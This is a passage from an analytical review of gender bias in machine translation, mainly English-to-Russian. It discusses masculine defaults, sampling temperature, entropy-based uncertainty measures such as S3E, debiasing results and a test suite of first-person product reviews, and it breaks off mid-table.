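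The type of training text may also matter. Magomedova and Slioussar (2023) studied how Russians make words agree with 43 job titles that have no feminine counterpart. They took their examples from the web because the Russian National Corpus and similar collections contain mainly edited text. Editors can change the agreement an author first wrote, so a system trained on newspapers may learn different agreement patterns from one trained on online forums.

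In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model copies these frequencies word by word. They used systems that translate spoken English into written Spanish, French and Italian, and chose ones trained on a single public dataset so that they could count the words in it. They looked at words that speakers apply to themselves, such as the Italian for "become", which is "diventato" for a man and "diventata" for a woman. On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of the occurrences of such a word in the training data.

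The main model sometimes produced the feminine form of a word even when the masculine form was more common in the training data. This was true of 173 of the 197 feminine words in its Spanish output, and the French and Italian results were similar. This model could use the speaker's voice as a cue to gender, so the result shows only that a cue can outweigh frequency.

In a second experiment, Conti and colleagues removed the cue by replacing the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder predicted each word only from the earlier words of the translation. The average probability of the masculine form, relative to the feminine, was then between 74% and 81%, higher than its share of the training data. For example, "diventato" had a 57% share in the data, but the decoder gave it a probability of 85%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned that masculine forms are more common in general,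 and applied this even to words whose two forms were similarly common. This exaggeration isn't inevitable, since a second type of model gave the masculine form a probability of only 63% to 64%.

### From a preference to a fixed choice

If a translation system always picks the most likely form, even a moderate preference for the masculine produces a masculine translation every time. Suppose the model gives the masculine verb after врач ("doctor") a probability of 70% and the feminine verb 30%. Picking the most likely form yields 100 masculine translations in every 100, while choosing at random according to those probabilities yields about 70.

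Many programs work between these two extremes. A setting called temperature, written *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before the draw and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the share of masculine verbs is

0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

| Temperature | Masculine verbs | Feminine verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
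| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 (always the likeliest) | 100% | 0% |

Output is less uniform over a whole test, because the form to which the model assigns the highest probability varies from sentence to sentence. If a system always picks that form and 85% of its translations are masculine, the masculine was the most probable form in 85% of the sentences, but the output does not show by how much.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in translation from German into English. The system produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it when it used sampling, but in only 4% when it used beam search. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the search method, because the model used with beam search had far less training. The researchers chose that model to compare outputs of equal quality, since beam search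 gives better translations overall.

Their fully trained models are better evidence. When the models translated into English, where the training text had more masculine pronouns, beam search shifted the output towards the masculine. When they translated into German, it shifted towards the feminine, because "sie" means "they" and the polite "you" as well as "she", so it is more common than "er" ("he"). Picking the most likely form evidently favours whichever form is more common, which in Russian text about people is usually the masculine.

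Other findings suggest that a system's output can be more imbalanced than its training text. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey chapter, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model and then used it to translate its own training text. The masculine singular "président" was already the most common form of the French word in the training text, and it was even more common in the output. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that techniques for making translation faster increased gender errors much more sharply than they affected standard quality scores.

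The search may discard the correct form. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) improved gender accuracy in three language pairs without retraining the models. They changed only the search and the choice among its results, so the models must already have been able to produce many of the correct forms.

Russian word order also influences the choice, because the noun usually comes before the verb and each word already in the translation affects the next. Врач can take a masculine or feminine verb, but in the invented example a masculine verb follows it 63% of the time, even though half the doctors are women. An adjective strengthens the effect. Speakers mostly say новый врач (novyy vrach, "new doctor") for a woman too, so a model that has learned from them will tend to write новый even if the English has "she". To match "she", it then has to put a feminine verb after two masculine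 words, which is standard Russian but less common than an entirely masculine sentence.

Russian has an everyday word for a woman teacher, учительница (uchitel'nitsa), so the verbs that follow учитель (uchitel', "teacher") are mostly masculine. A model that has written учитель is therefore likely to continue with a masculine verb. This explanation is inferred from how the models generate text. To measure the effect in Russian, researchers would have to compare the probabilities of masculine and feminine verb forms after different nouns.

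### Weak use of gender cues

A word like "she" in the English calls for the feminine form in Russian, but it has to outweigh the model's existing preference for the masculine. As a simplified calculation, suppose that "she" multiplies the odds of the feminine form by *k*. If the model initially favors the masculine by 70 to 30, the feminine becomes more likely only when *k* is above 2.3. At 85 to 15, *k* has to be above 5.7, and at 99 to 1 it has to be above 99. The word "he" doesn't have to change the odds, because the masculine is already more likely.

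Ordinary gender accuracy can hide a failure to use cues. On a test with equal numbers of men and women, a system that always chose the masculine would score 50%. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* introduced a stricter measure, minimal pair accuracy, and applied it to translation from English into Italian. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A pair counts as correct only if the translation of "librarian" has the right gender both times:

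minimal pair accuracy = pairs with both translations correct / all pairs

A system that always chose the masculine would score zero. All three systems in the study translated the librarian pair correctly, with "la bibliotecaria" for the woman and "il bibliotecario" for the man. None produced "la meccanica" for a woman mechanic. The word also means the science of mechanics in Italian, which may have made it a less likely choice, but the overall results showed the same pattern, with between 62% and 82% of the correct pairs involving jobs associated with women.

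*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to general language models, again with Italian. It compared three related models of the same size. Llama2 is a general model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on text in several languages, including parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of requests for translation tasks with good responses.

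They also measured what they call prior bias, the model's tendency toward one gender when the source has no gender cue. They replaced "he" and "she" with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". They counted masculine and feminine translations of the occupation, leaving out those where their program could not detect a gender.

| System (English to Italian) | Gender accuracy | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine when there is no cue |
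|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | not measured |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | not measured |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | not measured |
| Llama2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The first three systems are encoder-decoder models, and two of them did better than Llama2 despite being much smaller. Training on more translation text did not help either, since TowerBase did no better than Llama2 on any measure. With instruction tuning, accuracy for women rose from 23% in both earlier models to 52%, while accuracy for men fell from about 80% to 73%. Manna and colleagues do not know which part of the tuning was responsible. All three language models are old and small by today's standards, so the figures are more useful for showing how the errors arise than for judging current systems.

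Both studies also examined attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word contributes to the model's internal representation of another. The weights for one word add up to 1, so an even spread across a 13-word sentence would give each word about 0.08. In the encoder-decoder models, the weight linking the occupation to a feminine pronoun was concentrated in a few components and was well above that level there. For masculine pronouns, the weight was generally lower and more spread out across components. This fits the idea that only a feminine translation depends on a strong cue.

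However, a high weight doesn't guarantee the right gender. In the component that responded most, the weight on the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, yet TowerBase made no better use of the pronoun in its translations. The researchers also looked only at pairs that the models had translated correctly. In the earlier study, most of the correctly translated feminine examples were jobs associated with women, so a stereotype could have contributed to the pattern.

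The speech experiments give firmer evidence, because Conti and colleagues changed the input and observed the effect. When they masked the parts of the audio that mattered most to the choice of gender, between 52% and 67% of the feminine words in the main model's output became masculine. Only 19% to 25% of the masculine words became feminine.

These figures do not apply directly to Russian, because the Italian tests check the gender of the occupation noun, and in Russian a masculine noun is often correct for a woman. For one English-Russian system, Choubey and colleagues report 34% accuracy from an automatic check of the nouns but 80% from human judges who read a sample of the translations. The system was evidently using many of the cues.

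### Three explanations for the masculine

Grammar, word frequency and stereotypes about jobs could each lead a system to choose the masculine. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions when the source text is ambiguous about gender.

| Explanation | A job done mostly by women | A person with no stated job |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical default: the masculine is the convention when gender is unknown | Masculine | Masculine |
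| Raw frequency: each word takes its commoner form | Depends on the word | Depends on the word |
| Occupational stereotype: the form follows ideas about who does the job | Feminine | No preference |

The prior bias results suggest that stereotypes don't fully explain the choice of the masculine. Llama2 chose it 85% of the time, but a system that relied only on stereotypes would choose it about half the time, because the sentences contain about as many jobs associated with women as with men.

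For sentences where the pronoun does show gender, Manna and colleagues also report accuracy separately for jobs that fit the stereotype and jobs that go against it.

| Pronoun and job | Llama2 | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| "He", job associated with men | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| "He", job associated with women | 70.2% | 58.4% |
| "She", job associated with women | 39.5% | 65.4% |
| "She", job associated with men | 9.9% | 40.9% |

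For jobs associated with women, Llama2 was right more often with "he" than with "she", even though "she" fits the stereotype, so something more general than stereotypes must favour the masculine. Stereotypes still matter, because accuracy with either pronoun is 20 to 30 percentage points higher when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job. Instruction tuning reduced the advantage of "he" over "she" from more than 50 points to about 20 but left the effect of stereotypes about the same, so the general preference for "he" and the stereotyping seem to be partly separate problems.

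Basque uses the same word for "he" and "she", so it allows a test without any pronoun cue. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted an English test into 1,827 Basque sentences that mention occupations. Fifteen systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. The researchers then compared the gender of the translated job titles with employment statistics for the Basque Country.

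Every system used the masculine more than the statistics would suggest. The score for each job is the share of masculine translations divided by the share of men in the job, minus 1. The largest discrepancy was for "housekeeper", a job in which 96.5% of workers are women. Its average score in Spanish was 23.4, so masculine forms were about 24 times as common as men are in the job. The score can go higher in jobs with fewer men. The maximum is 27.6 for housekeepers but only slightly above 6 for hairdressers, of whom 86.2% are women. The score for hairdressers was 5.9, which implies an even larger share of masculine translations than for housekeepers.

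Unlike the stereotype explanation, the grammatical default predicts this outcome. But stereotypes, or something like them, had some influence. "Nurse" was the one occupation that several systems translated mostly in the feminine. Across occupations, the share of feminine translations rose somewhat with the share of women in the job. The correlation was strongest for GPT-5 in Spanish, at 0.487, so the employment figures account for about a quarter of the variation between jobs. For the weakest system it was 0.066.

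*ConGA* tests the masculine default beyond occupations. A linguist marked references to people, including words such as "I" and "you", in English sentences from recorded talks. Where the English was ambiguous and the Italian translation showed a gender, TowerInstruct chose the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, while mBART chose the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. Job stereotypes can hardly explain the translation of "you", so these results favour a general masculine pattern. However, TowerInstruct ran at a temperature of 0.2, which would have exaggerated any preference in the model.

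The choice of gender was not always consistent. When TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice", it used a feminine adjective for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice", though both described the same person.

Both systems did much better when the English showed that the person was a woman. TowerInstruct then used the feminine 104 times and the masculine 8 times, while mBART used them 88 and 25 times. On the constructed sentences about occupations, each system was right for only about half of the women. The two studies count errors differently, but natural speech may well contain clearer cues than test sentences. TowerInstruct never used the feminine for a man, and mBART did so twice.

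A Russian version of this study would probably find fewer gendered translations of ambiguous words. Italian marks gender in the plural, and both systems translated "they were completely convinced" with the masculine "convinti". The Russian убеждены (ubezhdeny, "convinced") is the same whether the group is male, female or mixed.

Grammar and frequency are harder to tell apart, because a model learns a grammatical convention only from text in which people follow it. Murillo and colleagues attribute the masculine default to both. Conti and colleagues' results are evidence against the narrow version of the frequency explanation, in which the model gives each word its more common form. A broader version fits better, in which the model learns from many words together that the masculine is usual and applies this to each of them. "Nurse" is an exception to this pattern, though it is unclear from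 this example whether the cause is the frequency of the feminine word or a stereotype.

In Russian, "nurse" would be an even weaker test of stereotypes, since the usual translation, медсестра (medsestra), is feminine anyway. The word врач (vrach, "doctor") is masculine, but speakers also use it for women. To account for such nouns, Staliūnaitė and colleagues marked which occupations in their test have one in Russian.

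## How much gender varies across sampled Russian translations

When a system translates "The doctor came" as врач пришёл (vrach prishyol), with a masculine verb, the output does not show how close the system came to writing the feminine пришла (prishla). Randomly sampling many translations of the same sentence can show this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) uses this method to test whether systems stay uncertain about gender when the English gives no cue. By the paper's main measure, three of the four systems tested on Russian are more uncertain without a cue than with one. But the gender of the Russian nouns varies less without a cue, and the main measure also responds to differences unrelated to gender.

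### Sentences, systems and samples

The study uses WinoMT, a set of test sentences that Stanovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. It takes 1,584 sentences about people in various occupations and compares versions with "he", "she" and the ambiguous "they". For example, three versions of one sentence describe a mechanic who called to say that the repair was complete.

Four systems translated the sentences into Russian, Ukrainian, Spanish and French. Two were the dedicated translation models OPUS-MT and M2M100. The third was a version of OPUS-MT that the researchers had altered to reduce gender stereotypes. The fourth, Tower+ 9B, is a 2025 language model that is strong at translation but can also do other tasks.

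The researchers drew 128 translations of each sentence from each system. At each step, the program discarded every token with a probability below a cutoff, which they give as 0.2, because very unlikely words tend to produce nonsense. This cutoff is high. Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, also drew 128 samples per sentence but used a cutoff of 0.02. Suppose a model gives the masculine verb after врач ("doctor") a probability of 0.85 and the feminine verb 0.15. Plain sampling would produce about 19 feminine verbs in 128 translations, and a cutoff of 0.2 would produce none. A model may therefore have given feminine forms some probability even if none appear in the samples.

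WinoMT has no translations, so the researchers hired professionals to translate 100 of its sentences into each language. The translators translated each sentence twice, once with a masculine form of the occupation and once with a feminine one, and marked which versions fitted the English. The researchers asked them to write what sounded natural to them as native speakers, even if it differed from prescribed usage. The translators' judgements agreed closely with WinoMT's gender labels.

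### Entropy as a measure of gender diversity

Entropy measures how varied a set of outcomes is. It is an average of surprisal, which is zero for an outcome that is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. If outcome *y* has probability p(y), then

surprisal: I(y) = −ln p(y)

entropy: H(Y) = the average of I(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Gender entropy is the most direct version of entropy for measuring how much gender varies across sampled translations. It is calculated over the gender of the noun for the person in question, such as "mechanic", which a program identifies by analysing word forms.

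| Feminine nouns in 128 samples | Share | Gender entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 32 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 64 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 128 | 100% | 0 |

With two genders, entropy has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, at an even split. It does not measure which gender a system favors, so a system that always uses the feminine and one that always uses the masculine both score zero.

Gender entropy has a more serious weakness for Russian, because it measures only the noun's gender. Suppose all 128 translations of "The doctor came" contain the masculine noun врач, but 64 have the masculine verb пришёл and 64 the feminine пришла. The entropy of the noun's gender is 0, as if the system always chose the same gender, even though the doctor is a woman in half the translations. The entropy of the verb's gender is ln 2, the highest possible value.

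### Similarity-sensitive entropy

Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a measure that takes in the whole sentence, similarity-sensitive Shannon entropy, or S3E. It comes from ecology, where researchers wanted a measure of biodiversity that would take account of how alike the species are. A wood with two kinds of oak is less diverse than one with an oak and a pine, although both have two species. Cheng and Vlachos adapted the measure to translations. A translation has low surprisal if it resembles the other samples, even if none of them matches it exactly:

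I(y) = −ln (average similarity between *y* and the samples)

S3E = the average of I(y) over the samples

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. A separate language model turns each translation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program calculates similarity by comparing the lists.

In the example with врач, each translation is identical to half of the samples and has some similarity *s* to the other half. Its average similarity is (1 + s)/2, so

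S3E = −ln ((1 + s)/2)

If the two versions had nothing in common, *s* would be 0 and S3E would be ln 2. In practice, two sentences that differ by one verb ending have very similar embeddings. If *s* is 0.98, S3E is only 0.01, so the change of gender would barely affect it. Cheng and Vlachos therefore raise every similarity to a power, which spreads out values close to 1. The powers that worked best in their tests were between about 55 and 400. A power of 148 reduces a similarity of 0.98 to 0.05, which raises S3E to 0.64.

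In the gender study, the researchers chose the power that made S3E correlate best with gender entropy, so that S3E would respond to gender. But S3E was intended to cover more than the noun, and this choice tuned it to match gender entropy, which is based on the noun.

S3E does capture gender variation in verbs. For one sentence with "she", OPUS-MT always used the masculine noun перевозчик (perevozchik) for a courier, but its verb for "thanked" varied between the feminine поблагодарила (poblagodarila) and the masculine поблагодарил (poblagodaril). Gender entropy was 0.00 and S3E was 0.65. As in the invented example, the translations varied in gender without changing the noun.

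### Two scores for bias

The researchers derive two scores from these measures. Relative surprisal applies when the English shows the person's gender. It compares a correct translation with an incorrect one:

ΔI = (I(correct) − I(incorrect)) / ½(I(correct) + I(incorrect))

The surprisal of each version depends on how closely it resembles the system's own samples. A system that uses gender cues should produce samples closer to the correct version than to the incorrect one, which makes the score negative. If the correct version has a surprisal of 2 and the incorrect one 3, the score is −1/2.5, or −0.4.

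Relative entropy compares sentences that show gender with ambiguous ones:

ΔH = (H(unambiguous) − H(ambiguous)) / ½(H(unambiguous) + H(ambiguous))

Here too, the desired score is negative, because the output should vary more when the English leaves the gender open. A biased system would get a positive score if its translations varied between masculine and feminine for a woman mechanic but were always masculine when the source had "they". A system that used the masculine for everyone, the most extreme form of the masculine default, would have a gender entropy of zero in both cases, so the formula would give it no score.

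### Results for Russian

The languages differed most on the sentence about the mechanic. With "he", OPUS-MT used only masculine nouns in all four languages. With "she", it used a feminine noun in 43 of the 128 Spanish samples, 72 of the Ukrainian and some of the French, but it produced no feminine construction in Russian. The masculine noun механик (mekhanik, "mechanic") can refer to a woman, but the system did not add a feminine verb to show her gender, although it did in some translations about the courier. S3E for these Russian samples was 0.00, so the 128 translations were practically identical. With "they", the nouns were masculine in every language.

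Over the whole test, relative surprisal in Russian was close to zero: 0.00 for OPUS-MT, −0.03 for both the debiased version and M2M100, and −0.09 for Tower+, which scored −0.30 in Spanish. The systems thus showed little preference for the correct gender in Russian, although the score may understate that preference. If the masculine noun is normal for a woman, the translator's two versions may differ in very few words, which limits how much their surprisal can differ.

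The relative entropy scores, based on S3E, look more favourable.

| System | S3E with "he" or "she" | S3E with "they" | Relative entropy as published | Relative entropy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1.56 | 1.68 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| M2M100 | 1.83 | 2.29 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Tower+ 9B | 3.15 | 3.63 | −0.48 | −0.14 |

Three of the four systems have the desired negative score. The published Russian score for Tower+ is the difference between its two entropies, without the division that the formula requires. With the division, the score is −0.14, which is still negative but now behind M2M100's. This matters because Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite the consistently negative scores of Tower+, the best translator of the four, as a sign that better models are less biased.

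Gender entropy, which the researchers report for every system except Tower+, points the other way.

| System | Gender entropy with "he" or "she" | Gender entropy with "they" |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| M2M100 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

All these values are low. A system would average 0.03 if it split evenly between the genders in about 4% of sentences and never varied in the others. The values are lower with "they" than with "he" or "she", so the nouns vary least where, by the study's standard, they should vary most. The figures are rough because the program that identifies gender mislabels some masculine nouns as neutral, but the difference is in the same direction for all three systems.

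Part of the explanation is that many Russian job titles have no accepted feminine form. The researchers found that sentences containing such nouns had less varied translations. For this analysis, they divided each sentence's entropy by the average for its three versions. The three resulting values always average 1, so a noun shared by all three versions should not affect their average, and the size of the reported effect is hard to interpret. The researchers report the same trend without the division, which is better evidence.

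### Comparison with Spanish, French and Ukrainian

Applying the formula to the published S3E values gives these scores for the four languages:

| System | Russian | Ukrainian | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| M2M100 | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Tower+ 9B | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The older systems do worse in Spanish and French than in the two Slavic languages. This surprised the researchers, because the same systems use gender cues better in Spanish and French. They conclude that a system that handles sentences with a clear gender well may not be appropriately uncertain about ambiguous ones.

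Gender entropy, however, falls with "they" in all four languages, for example from 0.21 to 0.13 for OPUS-MT in Spanish and from 0.20 to 0.14 in Ukrainian. Russian stands out mainly for its low values. Ukrainian is the most informative comparison because its grammar is similar to that of Russian, but feminine job titles are more accepted. OPUS-MT has higher gender entropy in Ukrainian than in Russian for both kinds of sentence, and it produced a feminine word for "mechanic" in Ukrainian but not in Russian. This fits the idea that the available vocabulary limits how much the nouns can vary. However, the two OPUS-MT models were also trained on different texts, so vocabulary may not be the only cause.

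### What S3E measures besides gender

S3E rises whenever translations differ in any way. If half the samples use врач пришёл and half use доктор пришёл (doktor prishyol), which also means "the doctor came", S3E is above zero even though gender does not vary. The published averages suggest that much of what S3E measures is variation of this kind. If the samples differed only in making one person consistently masculine or consistently feminine, S3E could not exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the Russian averages run from 0.97 to 3.63. Some translations mix masculine and feminine words for the same person, which allows a somewhat higher value, but hardly one above 3.

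The mechanic sentence suggests that the wording does not vary equally with all three pronouns. If it did, the comparison would still isolate gender. For OPUS-MT in Russian, S3E was 0.33 with "he", 0.00 with "she" and 0.37 with "they". The average of the first two is 0.165, so the formula gives a relative entropy of about −0.77, which is an excellent score even though the mechanic was never translated as a woman.

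The pronoun "they" could cause some of the variation. Russian has no established singular equivalent, so a system might write он (on, "he"), read "they" as plural and write они (oni, "they"), or avoid the pronoun. Varying between these choices would raise S3E without making the mechanic more likely to be a woman. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain the results for Spanish and French, where a system also has to choose between singular and plural. Counting the gender of verbs and pronouns separately in the Russian samples would show how much each contributes.

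Ambiguous sentences may also be harder to translate. Cheng and Vlachos developed S3E to detect low confidence in translation, and it predicted translation quality better than ordinary entropy did. The program COMET scores a translation by comparing it with a human one, in this case a professional translation. In Russian, Tower+'s average COMET score dropped from 88 for sentences with "he" or "she" to 79 for those with "they", and OPUS-MT's dropped from 86 to 77. Greater variation with "they" could therefore reflect difficulty as well as a balance between the genders.

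To check whether difficulty explained the variation, Staliūnaitė and colleagues divided the translations into low, medium and high quality. In the systems with negative scores, the extra variation for ambiguous sentences was typically greatest among the best translations, the opposite of what would be expected if difficulty were the only cause. Spanish scores also dropped by about nine points with "they", but S3E fell there for the older systems. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the check used only 100 sentences per language.

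Staliūnaitė and colleagues also respond to the wider objection that S3E reflects more than gender. They argue that relative surprisal agrees well with gender accuracy, so other variation cannot be large enough to obscure the effect of gender. They ranked the 16 combinations of system and language by both measures and found a correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be ideal because the rankings should be exact opposites. An earlier version of their study, without Tower+, found −0.78. Gender entropy and the plain probabilities of the translations showed no such relationship.

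This correlation is good evidence for relative surprisal but weaker evidence for relative entropy. Relative surprisal compares two human translations that differ in gender, so most other differences cancel out. Relative entropy compares the spread of two sets of samples without that control. The correlation is also limited evidence about Russian in particular. Much of it comes from differences between languages, with Spanish and French ahead on both measures, and from Tower+, which leads in every language. The other three systems have nearly the same gender accuracy in Russian (48.4% to 48.6%), and that measure often misjudges Russian nouns.

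The correlation did not recur on a second test, mGeNTE, which has 1,500 sentences and was used here for Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. It was −0.40, not statistically significant for 16 combinations. The researchers give two reasons. The "incorrect" translations in mGeNTE avoid gender instead of using the wrong one, so they should be less surprising to a system. The sentences were also not written to invoke stereotypes, which leaves smaller differences to detect. The first reason is convincing, since the test compares gendered wording with neutral wording. But it also means mGeNTE could not confirm the result, so support for the method still comes only from WinoMT.

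### The effect of debiasing on Russian

The altered version of OPUS-MT uses hard debiasing. A translation system represents each token as an embedding, and an occupation such as "mechanic" may lie closer to "he" than to "she". Hard debiasing uses word pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the direction in which gender varies, then removes that direction from the embeddings of occupations. Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, found that it worked best on occupations that the system stores as a single token, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues followed this approach.

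It made no notable difference to the Russian translations of the mechanic sentence. The system still produced no feminine construction with "she", and S3E stayed at 0.00. In Spanish, the number of feminine nouns rose from 43 to 55 out of 128. In Ukrainian it rose from 72 to 128, so every translation was correct. But the Ukrainian system also made the mechanic a woman in every translation with "they", replacing one fixed choice with another. The researchers say that relative entropy is positive in such a case, which would indicate more bias. But by the S3E values they publish for this sentence, it fell from 0.08 to −0.11, which indicates less.

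Across the full test, the results for Russian were mixed. Relative entropy worsened from −0.08 to 0.08, but the gender entropy of ambiguous sentences improved slightly, from 0.03 to 0.06. S3E fell with all the pronouns, so the debiased system also varied its translations less in general. Masculine forms of the occupation noun became 8.41% less common in Ukrainian, but no more than 2.49% less common in any of the other languages.

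Iluz and colleagues had already found that debiasing had little effect on Russian. On sentences that go against stereotypes, the best form of debiasing raised gender accuracy from 57.7% to 61.9% in German and from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. They suggest that Russian's complex word forms leave fewer occupations as single tokens (59%, compared with 65% in Hebrew and 83% in German). This explanation is incomplete, because Hebrew improved more than Russian with only a slightly higher share. They also judged gender by the noun, so they would miss an improvement in which the system kept врач and made the verb feminine.

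### Later work on sampled translations

No later study appears to have repeated these measurements in Russian with models released in 2026. The closest work concerns Chinese sentences with two possible meanings. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 English translations of each sentence from models in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, grouped the translations by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones in every model.

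Mo and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning. One Chinese phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before tuning, a Qwen2.5 model gave the first meaning in 40% of its translations and the second in 42%. After tuning, it always gave the first. They conclude that tuning makes models overconfident, because the difference in entropy between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences shrank in all the models they compared. But total entropy also shrank. On the relative entropy formula, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's score weakened from −0.21 to −0.15, while the smallest Qwen3 model's improved from −0.21 to −0.28.

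If gender behaves the same way, a tuned model may give the same gender each time a user repeats a request. This is compatible with Manna and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning made masculine translations less common in Italian. They counted masculine and feminine forms across many sentences, and a model can use the feminine in more sentences while varying less between repeated translations of each one.

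## Translating "I" when the speaker's gender is unknown

A system translating "I bought this" has to choose between the masculine я купил (ya kupil) and the feminine я купила (ya kupila). Both are everyday standard Russian. Nobody hears купила as derogatory or feminist, and unlike the verb in врач пришла (vrach prishla, "the doctor came"), it doesn't clash with a masculine-looking noun. If systems still mostly write купил, the lack of an accepted feminine noun cannot be the reason.

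The output is also easier to interpret because я купил, unlike врач пришёл (vrach prishyol), does not ordinarily refer to a woman. The grammatical default could still influence the output if a translator extends it out of habit to an "I" of unknown gender. Ordinary Russian text contains few examples of this, because people writing about themselves know their own gender.

*GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It examines 40 systems' Russian translations of 1,000 English product reviews from Amazon, 100 in each of ten categories. It is a test suite, a set of texts that outside researchers contribute to the yearly WMT comparison to examine one problem. The organisers add these texts to the main test, developers translate everything together, and the researchers get back the translations of their own texts (WMT, 2026).

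### From words to a score

A program searches each translated review for words that show the writer's gender, mostly past-tense verbs and adjectives, and gives the whole review one label. In one review from the researchers' earlier work, a customer has just received a fake MAC cosmetic and is "super upset", and two words in the Russian version can show the customer's gender.

| "Received" | "Upset" | Label |
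|---|---|---|
| получил (poluchil) | расстроен (rasstroyen) | m (masculine) |
| получила (poluchila) | расстроена (rasstroyena) | f (feminine) |
| получил | расстроена | mixed |
| wording that shows no gender | wording that shows no gender | x |

Only words about the writer are evidence of the writer's gender. If a customer complains that сумка порвалась (sumka porvalas', "the bag tore"), the verb is feminine because the noun for "bag" is feminine.

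The gender score for a system is

gender score = 100 × (m − f) / N

where *m* and *f* are the numbers of masculine and feminine reviews and *N* is the number of all reviews, including those labelled mixed or x. The score runs from −100, if every review is feminine, to 100, if every review is masculine. Changing the cosmetics review from masculine to feminine would lower a system's score by 0.2 points, since *m* falls by one and *f* rises by one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 499 masculine and 482 feminine reviews, so its score is 100 × (499 − 482) / 1,000, or 1.7. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski treat scores between −10 and 10 as balanced.

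### Results for the 2025 systems

Across all 40 systems, 65% of the Russian reviews were masculine and 31% feminine, for an overall score of 33.8. Individual systems scored from −1.8 to 98.5. Seven were within the balanced range, and the other 33 leaned masculine. The table shows a selection of the systems.

| System | Masculine | Feminine | Mixed | x | Gender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex | 481 | 499 | 3 | 17 | −1.8 |
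| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 499 | 482 | 3 | 16 | 1.7 |
| ONLINE-G | 412 | 389 | 189 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Tower+ 9B | 579 | 408 | 4 | 9 | 17.1 |
| Claude 4 | 590 | 386 | 4 | 20 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 607 | 374 | 1 | 18 | 23.3 |
| NLLB | 896 | 60 | 15 | 29 | 83.6 |
| TranssionMT | 985 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 98.5 |

TranssionMT never produced a consistently feminine review. Vocabulary and the rules of agreement can't explain this, because the feminine купила ("bought") is as correct as the masculine купил.

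Larger models were not reliably more balanced. Tower+ scored 17.1 with 9 billion parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers) and 40.6 with 72 billion, where a lower score means more balanced. In the EuroLLM family, the larger model did better, scoring 35.5 while the smaller one scored 66.7.

Serbian past-tense verbs also show the writer's gender, so the same reviews in Serbian provide a comparison. ONLINE-G, an online translator identified only by that label, scored 2.3 in Russian and 86.7 in Serbian, while ONLINE-B scored 46.9 in Russian and 3.7 in Serbian. Because both languages require the same choice, differences this large must come mainly from how each service handles each language, for instance from its training text.

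### Why a balanced total can hide stereotypes

The type of product strongly affected the choice of gender. The table shows gender scores for all 40 systems together and for three of them separately.

| Product category | All systems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 85.1 | 77 | 88 | 90 |
| Musical instruments | 84.5 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| Automotive | 83.0 | 71 | 86 | 95 |
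| Tools and home improvement | 63.2 | 33 | 54 | 91 |
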